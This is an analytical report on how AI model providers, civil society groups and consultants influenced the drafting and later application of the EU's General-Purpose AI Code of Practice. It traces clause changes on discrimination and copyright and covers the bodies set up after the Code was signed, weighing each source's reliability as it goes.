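The AI Office promised to write minutes and give them to everyone in the plenary. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) narrowed this to "high-level" minutes and put the discussions under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A civil society group reading the minutes could therefore have learned, for example, that some providers opposed a testing duty, but not which ones.

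Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the minutes of the workshops. This matters more than it would for an ordinary meeting, because the EU's other records probably do not cover the workshops well. The chairs led the discussions by asking questions, so the Transparency Register's exclusion for requested expertise may well apply. The chairs were also outside experts, so they did not have to publish their meetings as Commission managers do.

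### What the other participants described

About 350 organisations that were not model providers took part, including campaign groups, European companies, small businesses and publishers. Most of what is known about their experience comes from people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

Participants in working group meetings had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and could vote for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office would normally take the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said that there was no chat and that people could react to speakers only with emojis. Participants also could not unmute themselves. The AI Office gave some of them speaking slots, but the deadline to apply for a slot on a document could fall before anyone had seen it.

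Voting on questions is a sensible way to run a meeting with hundreds of people and keeps the loudest from taking all the time, but it disadvantages small groups. A question about translators' rights may matter a great deal to 20 people and still lose to ten questions that each interest 50. Sources also said that the AI Office sometimes avoided controversial questions. That would be a more serious fault, but the report gives no example.

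Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, an association of writers' organisations, asked for a full list of the individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find people who might support her. Providers needed a list much less because there were few of them, they met each other at the workshops, and many belong to the same trade associations.

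The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. Many civil society groups had only one or two people following the Code, so they could not easily set aside a week for it. The Writers' Council complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, about a "rushed procedure".

Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop with the chairs. They got one after the third draft, but van der Geest said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. By then, providers had had several chances to argue for larger changes.

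The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others considered leaving but stayed. One anonymous representative worried that taking part would give the Code undeserved legitimacy, but also that the minimum standards would fall further if groups like theirs were absent. Providers did not face this dilemma because the AI Office needed them to sign the finished text.

### How far to trust these accounts

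Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their report on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. The people they quote on how the meetings ran work for non-profits, think tanks or writers' organisations, and none is a chair, an AI Office official or a provider's employee. The Commission did not reply to the two groups before publication.

The interviews are good evidence of what the quoted people saw firsthand. Hundreds of others attended the same online meetings and could have contradicted the description of muted microphones and Slido votes, and participants know whether they received minutes. The interviews are much weaker evidence about the provider workshops, which the civil society groups could not attend. The chairs may have pressed providers hard in those sessions or mostly listened.

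It is also unclear how typical the interviewees were. They had complaints, and a campaign against corporate lobbying is likely to hear from people who do. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) repeats the report's conclusions, but the council's officers were among those interviewed, so it is not independent support. A survey of all participants would be a better test of how common such complaints were.

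### The replies

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected the criticism, saying that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim seems inconsistent with the Commission's announcements, which offered providers workshops in addition to the plenary. He may have meant the plenary, working groups and written comments, which were open to everyone on the same formal terms.

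Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers were indeed outnumbered, making up a little over 30 of the nearly 400 organisations, or about 8%. This could matter when participants voted on questions, and perhaps if the chairs noticed that dozens of comments made the same point. But the chairs did not count votes on the text, and only the providers got to discuss every draft with them in a small group.

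The better defence of the workshops is that the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models a more central role than other groups. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up codes of practice, while civil society, industry, academia and others may support the process. Providers have to follow the Code, and the AI Office needed their expertise. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Office gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

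Article 56 can justify inviting providers to the workshops, but it does not explain why the other participants did not receive the minutes the AI Office had voluntarily promised them, or why civil society had to wait until the third draft for a workshop. The AI Office could have fixed both problems without taking anything away from providers.

Broscheid and Coen argue that officials get better information from a small forum than from a crowded one. This may explain why developers had separate workshops in addition to the 1,000-person plenary. But the same reasoning would support small workshops for rights holders or independent testers, whose knowledge the chairs needed too.

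### The consultants

The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. They won the work under a framework contract from 2022.

Accounts of the contractors' role differ. The AI Office said that contractors would help with logistics and administration, such as consolidating comments. According to MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, consultants would manage the drafting process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three contractors handled communications, prepared meetings by collecting questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone would not say what it did, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not respond.

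Summarising is the task with the most room for influence. Thirteen unpaid people with other jobs could hardly study every submission, so they may well have relied on some summaries. A summary that cut a writers' association's objection to one line but gave Microsoft's a paragraph would have affected the Code without anyone lobbying. However, Corporate Europe Observatory gives no example of a slanted summary, and outsiders could detect one only by comparing the summaries with the original comments.

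All three organisations had links to model providers:

- Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Wavestone is also a partner of Amazon's cloud business and has worked with Google's.
- Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024.
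- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and can give input on its research priorities.

Earlier press reports said Wavestone had no model providers as clients. This may be true, since the customers of a partner that installs Copilot are Microsoft's users, but Wavestone still earns more when more companies adopt the product. The link between CEPS and the providers looks weaker, since even at the top rate the five companies together would pay it €150,000 a year.

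It is also unclear whether these interests favoured a light Code or a demanding one. Wavestone advises companies on complying with the AI Act, and a long and demanding Code could bring it more of that work. But a consultancy that also sells a provider's products has a reason to want a light Code.

EU law requires the Commission to reject a contractor if a conflicting interest could affect its ability to do the work independently. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has co-written a report for the Parliament on conflicts of interest, told Corporate Europe Observatory that ties to an industry do not automatically amount to such a conflict and that the Commission has wide discretion. He thought the ties might still be politically problematic, and that it mattered whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. The Commission had asked bidders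 about conflicts of interest, but neither it nor the consultants have disclosed the answers.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In early June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules on general-purpose AI and that the Commission should have rejected the two consultancies. The Commission had not answered the groups' follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

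They had reason to hope for a result. In 2020 Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, examined the Commission's decision to hire the asset manager BlackRock for a study on banking supervision. She concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" about a possible conflict of interest, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. The EU later tightened its rules on bidders with professional conflicts of interest, and the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration* page links this change to an inquiry of this kind.

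In April 2023 the same two groups complained about the Commission's contract with RBB Economics for a study of merger policy. The consultancy had close ties to Google, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *We won! Commission cancels contract with Google's ally*. The Commission cancelled the contract during the inquiry because people might see the study as biased, and the European Ombudsman (2023) closed the case that November.

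The complaint about the Code seems to have had no comparable result. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on it or announced an inquiry. In spring 2026 Anjinho listed three open inquiries on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none was about the consultants. One followed a complaint from an MEP and concerns possible gaps between the Act and the Code, including on the reporting of energy use. Another concerns how the Commission oversees the development of AI standards. Anjinho may have rejected the complaint about the consultants, closed it without publicity or left it pending.

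An inquiry would in any case have been unlikely to affect the Code, because the chairs finished it about five weeks after the two groups announced their complaint. In the RBB case, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry two months after receiving the complaint.

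## Meetings and lobby papers alongside the drafting of the Code

Model providers kept lobbying in private while they took part in drafting the Code. They met Commission officials, sent papers to national governments and hinted that they might not sign. The US government also wrote to the Commission opposing the Code. In March 2025 the chairs published a third draft with changes that Google and Microsoft had asked for. The final Code, published in July, reversed some of these changes and took others further in the companies' direction.

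### Meetings with the Commission

At a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants outweighed model developers. Google already had formal ways to object to the second draft. It could send written comments until 15 January, and the chairs invited it to a workshop after every draft. At the private meeting, it could criticise the drafting procedure to the institution that ran it, with no other participant there to reply.

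The Commission's minutes also record that six American companies met an official in the cabinet of Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. Her cabinet did not write the Code, but she was politically responsible for the AI Office, and the Commission had to approve the final text. Cabinets must now publish minutes, so outsiders can learn more about this meeting than civil society participants learned about the providers' workshops.

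Meta and Google also criticised the Code publicly. About a week later, at an international AI summit in Paris in February, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The companies may have prompted the promise, but the new Commission had also made competitiveness its priority and was dropping a proposed directive that would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI.

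Most participants saw no new text between the third draft and the finished Code. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had met separately with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version. That would have been a large advantage, because these companies could have objected to particular sentences while everyone else had to guess what the drafters had changed.

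Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025 and Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit, so they may well have had good sources. But their article is an opinion piece and gives no company names, dates or documents on this point. If they are right, the Commission's assurance in the spring that everyone took part "through the same channels" was no longer true by June.

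### Papers for national governments

Companies had reason to lobby national governments because those governments sit on the AI Board, which had to assess the finished Code alongside the Commission. A government that agreed with Google could also raise Google's objections as its own when the Board's subgroup met the chairs.

Google and Microsoft argued in confidential papers to member states that the Code's requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act" and would hold back innovation. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have seen these papers. Meta was making the same argument in public, and in a confidential paper it called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

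The argument about scope was a good one to put to governments because the Code is supposed to explain how to comply with the Act without adding to it, and an official can defend that principle without seeming to do a company a favour. But the Act is vague about what providers must do, so almost any detail in the Code goes beyond the words of the law, including details that companies would welcome.

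BusinessEurope wrote to the Swedish ministry in charge of AI policy that copyright was the "make or break" chapter, because it concerned how companies collect the data their models need. Someone at a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had also resisted outside evaluation of models, but far less strongly than it resisted the rules on copyright.

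Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two competitors coordinated their positions down to small details. They must at least have had a common source, possibly a trade association's draft that both copied. Either way, a government would have received one argument from what looked like two independent companies.

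### The American government's letter

Kroet reported that in April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code. According to Bloomberg, as cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in applying the AI Act.

The letter came more than a month after the third draft, so it cannot explain the changes in that draft. But American pressure had started earlier. Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit that regulation could "kill" AI, and in the same month the Trump administration issued an executive order threatening tariffs on countries that tax or fine large American technology companies. The chairs and the AI Office would have known about both while working on the third draft.

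Corporate Europe Observatory says that the companies "weaponised" the US government, but it cites no document in which a company asked for the letter. The Biden administration had sent a similar complaint about the AI Act in 2022, so Washington's opposition did not depend on the companies' good relations with Donald Trump. The opposition did help the companies, because a refusal to sign looks more serious when the company's government is talking about tariffs.

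The public learned of the letter from the press. It did not have to appear in any EU record of lobbying, because the Transparency Register excludes foreign governments.

### Two clauses in four versions

The clauses on discrimination and on copyright in bought or borrowed datasets show most clearly how the text changed. The European Commission published the first draft in November 2024 and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December. Google and Microsoft's objections seem to be about the second draft, since they quote its wording.

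| | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Copyright in third-party datasets |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks that signatories must assess | Reasonable checks before signing a contract for a dataset |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the list, with examples | Checks, plus efforts to get assurances from the supplier, test whether they are plausible and, where they are insufficient, examine random samples |
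| Google and Microsoft's position | Should be optional | The copyright measures "reverse the burden of proof" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's web crawlers obeyed robots.txt |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Not a named compulsory risk, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights | No commitment |

A web crawler is a program that collects pages from the internet, and robots.txt is a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers may not collect.

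### Why discrimination became optional

The first draft listed six systemic risks and the second draft five, including discrimination in both cases. The second draft gave the example of companies using a model in automated decisions that illegally discriminate against large numbers of people. The third draft listed only four compulsory risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

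The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, campaigned against the change. According to its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), providers had to set risk levels in advance, including the level they considered unacceptable, only for compulsory risks, and outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified. A provider that left out discrimination would therefore not have had to set an unacceptable level for it, and assessors would not have had to question the omission.

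Google and Microsoft had asked for this change. After the first draft, CDT had instead asked the chairs to broaden the risk by dropping the words "large-scale" and "illegal", arguing that discrimination against a small minority might not count as large-scale and that it was unclear how existing discrimination law applied to AI models (CDT, 2024). The chairs kept both words in the second draft and moved the risk to the optional list in the third.

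The chairs had a legal reason, since the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Small and old models discriminate too, so discrimination is arguably not specific to the most capable models. The chairs also said that other parts of the Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, were better suited to dealing with it.

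CDT replied that the Act's own recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. It also argued that the other laws leave gaps:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to products, not to the models underneath. If a product built on a model is not classed as high-risk, they may not apply at all.
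- The Digital Services Act requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights only on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only large companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and it does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This directly counters the claim that discrimination is unrelated to capability, although one finding about one dialect can't settle the question.

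CDT makes the stronger argument about gaps. The chairs' reading of the Act seems at least as good as CDT's, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

The law did not change between December and March, which weakens the legal explanation. The second draft quoted the same definition of systemic risk and still listed discrimination as compulsory. The definition may have allowed the change, but it does not explain why the chairs made it when they did.

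The chairs may have reconsidered on their own. They had warned in December that they had had little time since the first draft, and that the parts they had left unchanged were not final. The AI Office had also noted in the second draft that the list of risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for companies that do not sign the Code. The chairs had received 336 written submissions on the second draft, and some may have made the same point as Google and Microsoft.

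There is some evidence of a political motive too. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) report that a participant in the March 2025 civil society workshop spoke of the need to reduce the requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. The workshop's rules prevented them from naming the participant. The remark would be much stronger evidence if it came from a chair or a Commission official than from a guest.

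Corporate Europe Observatory slightly overstates the companies' success. It says that the chairs introduced the split between compulsory and weaker risks in the second draft, which "offered additional lobby opportunities". But the first draft already had a weaker category of risks that signatories "may identify", so Google and Microsoft only needed one item moved into it.

The two papers therefore probably did not cause the change on their own. More likely, the companies made a defensible legal argument to several audiences at once, while the chairs wanted to simplify the text and the Commission wanted to look friendly to innovation.

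### Why the check on datasets disappeared

Developers train models partly on data they collect themselves and partly on datasets from others. Under the first draft, a provider would have carried out "reasonable" checks before signing a contract for a dataset. Under the second, it would have asked suppliers of private datasets for assurances about copyright and checked whether these were plausible. Where it lacked sufficient assurances, particularly for public datasets, it would have analysed a random sample. It would also have kept a record of the assurances and, unless it was a small company, of its own assessments.

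Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures in the drafts would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and so reverse the burden of proof. Their concern about the practical effect was reasonable, since an author who sues could use written records of doubtful datasets. But under the second draft, the Code was without prejudice to copyright law and did not require a check of each work. The European Writers' Council sees the burden as falling on writers, and its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, said of the companies that "they never asked, and now we have to prove they used it".

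In the third draft, a provider had only to make reasonable efforts to learn whether the content in a dataset came from crawlers that obeyed robots.txt, and looking at the supplier's website could be enough. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes this as a limit on the scope of the earlier commitments. The result was weaker than the first draft in most respects, so the chairs did more than undo their December additions.

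Meta used LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books, to train its Llama 3 model. Checking whether a crawler had obeyed robots.txt would not reveal whether such books were pirated. The NGO Open Future concluded that the third draft would not cover many ways of collecting data, including downloading pirated books. Copyright law would still apply to them, but an author would have to go to court to enforce it.

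The final Code has no commitment on third-party datasets. The chairs deleted the measure, according to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*. They may have thought the check was too weak to keep, or traded it for the stricter crawling rules they added at the same time. Slaughter and May attributes part of the Code's two-month delay to the difficulty of satisfying both AI developers and the creative industries, which is consistent with a trade.

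The legal limits of the Act explain less here than they do for discrimination. The Act requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and that duty does not exempt data that someone else collected. The chairs could have kept a check on datasets without going beyond the Act, although it did not require one. In their introductory note to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) say that the draft keeps the core of the earlier drafts "in a simplified and clearer form", but they do not explain why the checks became so much narrower.

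Organisations other than technology companies also criticised the copyright section. COMMUNIA, an association that defends users' rights in copyright, objected to a neighbouring measure under which providers would make reasonable efforts to ensure that they had lawful access to protected content. COMMUNIA (2025) reports that this measure drew some of the strongest opposition in the second round. COMMUNIA thought the wording could conflict with EU law on lawful access, and welcomed the chairs' decision to replace it with a promise not to get around paywalls and similar barriers. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels economic think tank, found even the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright". The chairs may therefore not have been responding only to Google when they loosened the copyright section, though neither source shows that anyone outside industry wanted the dataset checks removed.

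Corporate Europe Observatory overstates the industry's gains in this section too, saying that a prohibition on uses of a model that infringe copyright became mere "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. The third draft still required signatories to forbid such uses in their terms and conditions, though the chairs now exempted open-source models from that rule. The phrase "reasonable efforts" applied to a separate commitment to stop models memorising protected works, which had previously required "best efforts".

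### What moved against the providers

People who had written the AI Act protested against the third draft. Eight current and former MEPs told Virkkunen of their "great concern" about its treatment of fundamental rights. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe a public letter in which the Act's lead negotiators argued that systemic risk can come from how widely a model is used, not only from its advanced capabilities. Their article belongs to the same campaign, since Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT and co-author Caroli worked on the Act as an adviser to an MEP.

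Civil society groups also sent Virkkunen a letter. According to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they objected to the downgrading of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The first draft left the treatment of intimate images as an open question, and the second listed them among the additional risks that signatories had to consider. The third draft made even that consideration voluntary, so the groups were right that the images had been downgraded, although they had never been on the compulsory list.

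The final Code met the critics part of the way. Under the rules that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out, a signatory identifies systemic risks in two ways. It must always include a short list of specified risks, and it must also work through a process of its own:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and be systemic, based on broad types of risk. These types include fundamental rights, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes.
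2. It analyses features of each risk, such as its nature and sources.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks of this model.

The signatory must then fully analyse any risk it identifies as systemic, including by testing the model. When compiling the list, it must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's panel of independent scientists. If either warned that a model was discriminating against job applicants, for example, the provider could not ignore the warning.

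Google and Microsoft still got the main thing they had asked for, because discrimination did not return to the list of specified risks. The provider makes the final decision and can conclude that discrimination is not specific to its model's advanced capabilities, but it must now consider the question. The MEPs and civil society groups can fairly claim some of the credit for this requirement, although the chairs published no draft between March and July that would show when or why they changed the text.

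Rights holders also gained from the final version. Slaughter and May lists several changes in their favour:

- Signatories must exclude certain piracy websites from crawling, where the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts.
- They must identify and respect some other machine-readable ways of refusing permission besides robots.txt, where the third draft asked for best efforts.
- Providers of open-source models must warn users that the model may not be used to infringe copyright.
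- Signatories must act on rights holders' complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

The final Code therefore gives more protection than the third draft to authors whose work appears on a website, but less to authors whose books are in a dataset that a provider downloads from someone else.

Even the third draft included some changes that went against the industry. CDT, otherwise very critical, credited the chairs with strengthening the requirement for independent outside assessment before a provider puts a model on the market, so the resistance to outside evaluation had evidently not succeeded at that stage. CDT also welcomed a new requirement for providers to identify how they would decide against releasing a model whose risks they could not reduce enough.

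Providers did better on what they must tell the public. CDT points out that the second draft encouraged them to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed, while the third called for publication only where it was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. COMMUNIA found the same shift in the copyright section, where commitments to inform the public became commitments to inform rights holders, and says the final Code kept this approach. Slaughter and May, by contrast, reads the final text as requiring providers to publish information about their crawlers. Both say the Code only encourages providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy.

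The chairs also removed the key performance indicators, such as a target that a provider's safety framework should describe procedures for 100% of the relevant commitments. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they presented this as simplification and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The loss was probably small, because many of the indicators measured whether a document existed, and a company can write a document without making its model any safer.

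### The bargain over signatures

The Commission needed signatures because a voluntary code would have looked like a failure if the largest providers ignored it. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati likewise argue that some people in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by whether the companies signed, which let providers weaken the text by threatening to refuse.

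According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory instead reports that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. The difference matters because a company that has definitely refused can no longer use its signature to bargain. Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign.

Nemitz and Oueslati thought that the Commission had more leverage than it was using. Companies that refuse to sign the Code have to put a lot of effort into showing that their own methods work as well. The Commission could also give the Code general validity, making it the official yardstick for all providers, including those that hadn't signed, and could even choose a stricter version. They also said that a court in the United States might treat a company's failure to follow the Code as negligence.

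These points are reasonable, but the stronger measures also carried risks. Companies that believed the Code went beyond the Act could have challenged an imposed version in court. The Commission would also have been imposing it while the United States was threatening tariffs over European regulation of American technology companies.

Nemitz and Oueslati also expected the companies to "complain, then comply". Google once said it could not handle requests to remove search results under the EU's right to be forgotten, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Most of the large providers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also signed. The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code in August 2025.

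Three companies made their objections known:

| Company | Decision | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Refused to sign | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Signed only the safety and security chapter | The other parts would harm innovation, and the copyright rules overreach |
| Google | Signed the whole Code | Departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe |

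Meta's reason for not signing was the objection about scope that Google and Microsoft had raised in their papers to governments months earlier. Google and Microsoft still signed, so that objection cannot have been decisive. If the chairs weakened the dataset checks to win Meta's signature, they failed. It is harder to tell whether weaker checks won Google's signature, because Google might have signed a stricter text too.

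xAI signed only one chapter of the Code, so it could use the Code to show that it met its duties on systemic risk but had to find another way to show that it met those on documentation and copyright. Because companies could sign chapters separately, they could accept the one that suited them without the one they most disliked.

The Commission also said, in its published answers to common questions, that if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would not regard it as having broken the Code or reproach it for violating the Act. The AI Office would assume good faith and work with the company towards full compliance. Slaughter and May reports that some commentators saw this as an incentive to sign, at a time when it was uncertain how many big providers would.

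In the first year, the Commission gave up little by making the promise. It could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so a company that refused to sign did not face a fine before then either.

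## Company influence after the Code was signed, 2025 to 2026

Model providers that signed the Code have a standing role in how the AI Office applies it through the Signatory Taskforce, a committee of signatories and the AI Office set up on 30 January 2026. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes civil society, did not meet until June. Companies also lobbied on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that postponed many duties for high-risk AI. The package left the main duties on general-purpose models in place, and the AI Office began to enforce them in August 2026.

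### The Signatory Taskforce

The Taskforce is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently. Only signatories can join. Werner, who writes for an AI auditing company, reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (2026) that most have joined. Meta refused to sign, so it cannot join. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission credits the signatories with establishing the Taskforce, but the AI Office chairs it and calls its meetings.

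Taskforce members exchange views on how to carry out the Code's commitments and discuss new research. They can also comment on guidance documents, and the AI Office tells them what it expects of companies. The Taskforce makes no binding decisions, and its comments do not replace public consultations. But a provider can comment on guidance both in the Taskforce and in a public consultation, while a writers' association is guaranteed only the consultation.

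The AI Office must convene the Signatory Taskforce at least once a year, and members can ask for more meetings. The Taskforce met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes the meeting in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office explained how providers could look for systemic risks using data on how people use a model after its release. The discussion then turned to "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies put in their safety frameworks. These clauses let a company exceed its own limits if a competitor has released a system that may be unsafe. The AI Office wanted companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

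The members also discussed copyright. COMMUNIA and Slaughter and May had interpreted the Code differently on whether providers must tell the public, or only rights holders, how they collect data. At the July meeting the AI Office took a position closer to Slaughter and May's, telling signatories to make information on how they respect copyright reservations publicly available. Companies can use the Taskforce to ask for concessions, but the AI Office can also use it to press them. The AI Office also explains there what parts of the Code mean, and rights holders, who have a direct interest in those explanations, are not members.

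The AI Office has published the Taskforce's rules and list of members, and has promised to register meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. CADE's account of the July meeting gives the AI Office's views but none of the companies', so it doesn't show whether any provider objected to the limits on marginal-risk clauses or whether the AI Office had started with a stricter position. A Commission manager who met Google alone would normally have to publish minutes recording the positions expressed. An arranged private meeting may therefore leave a fuller record than a Taskforce meeting at which several providers argue about the same rule.

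Oleart and Flores Moleón, two academics, think large technology companies are becoming "co-stewards" of the EU's AI rules, a role that goes beyond ordinary consultation. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, they reached this conclusion by comparing the AI Act, the Code and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. The companies help define what risk assessment means in practice, and they have much of the computing power and expertise that public authorities rely on. CircleID notes that this is an interpretation of the framework, not a finding that companies have displaced the regulator. The AI Office still judges whether a provider complies, and a provider can comply without signing the Code.

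### The Advisory Forum

Article 67 of the AI Act sets up the Advisory Forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act. According to *The Advisory Forum* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the forum's membership must be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests, and its commercial members between small and large companies. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the three European standards organisations have permanent seats.

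The Commission stopped taking applications for the Forum in September 2025 and did not announce the members until 1 June 2026. In April more than 30 civil society groups and academics complained to the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, that they could not find out when the Forum would start or how the Commission was choosing members. In their letter, published as Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026), they welcomed the AI Office's occasional consultations but argued that most discussion was between the AI Office and the AI Board, so only groups with good contacts in Brussels could contribute effectively. The Forum first met on 19 June, ten days before the Omnibus amendments to the AI Act received final approval, so it had no realistic chance to advise on them.

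| | Signatory Taskforce | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies that signed the Code | 174 members from companies, civil society and academia |
| Started | 30 January 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
| Known meetings by late November 2026 | At least four | Two |
| Subject | How to apply the Code | Any part of the AI Act |
| Advice | Can comment on guidance | Gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks |

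Over 700 applicants competed for the 174 places on the Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reports that only 36 members, about a fifth, represent organisations with non-profit status. ECNL coordinated the April letter and has a seat on the Forum itself. It treats the 36 as the groups that work for rights and the public interest, but legal status is a rough guide to this. Trade associations are often non-profits in law, which would make the figure too high, while academics may count as non-commercial without belonging to a non-profit. Checking whether the Forum meets the Act's balance rule would require classifying all 174 members.

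The Forum's leadership is balanced between commercial and non-commercial views. In November the members elected a co-chair for each side to serve two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT, who had campaigned against the third draft of the Code, and the commercial co-chair is Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. At the same meeting the members adopted rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents, two subjects the AI Office wants advice on.

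On the same day as the Forum, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that will concentrate on general-purpose models (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The panel gives the AI Office technical knowledge that it had to get largely from providers during the drafting of the Code, though the providers still had a four-month head start.

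### The standards committees

Under the AI Act, providers can rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards are ready. Private European standards organisations write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. An expert from a non-profit described the Code to Corporate Europe Observatory as "standards-light" and expected it to set the tone for what comes later.

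For AI, the work belongs to a joint committee of two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21. The two bodies do not publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct forbids members from revealing who else takes part. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, researchers searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who were, by their own account or a colleague's, involved in the committee. They found 143:

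| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most companies had one representative, but Microsoft and IBM had four each.

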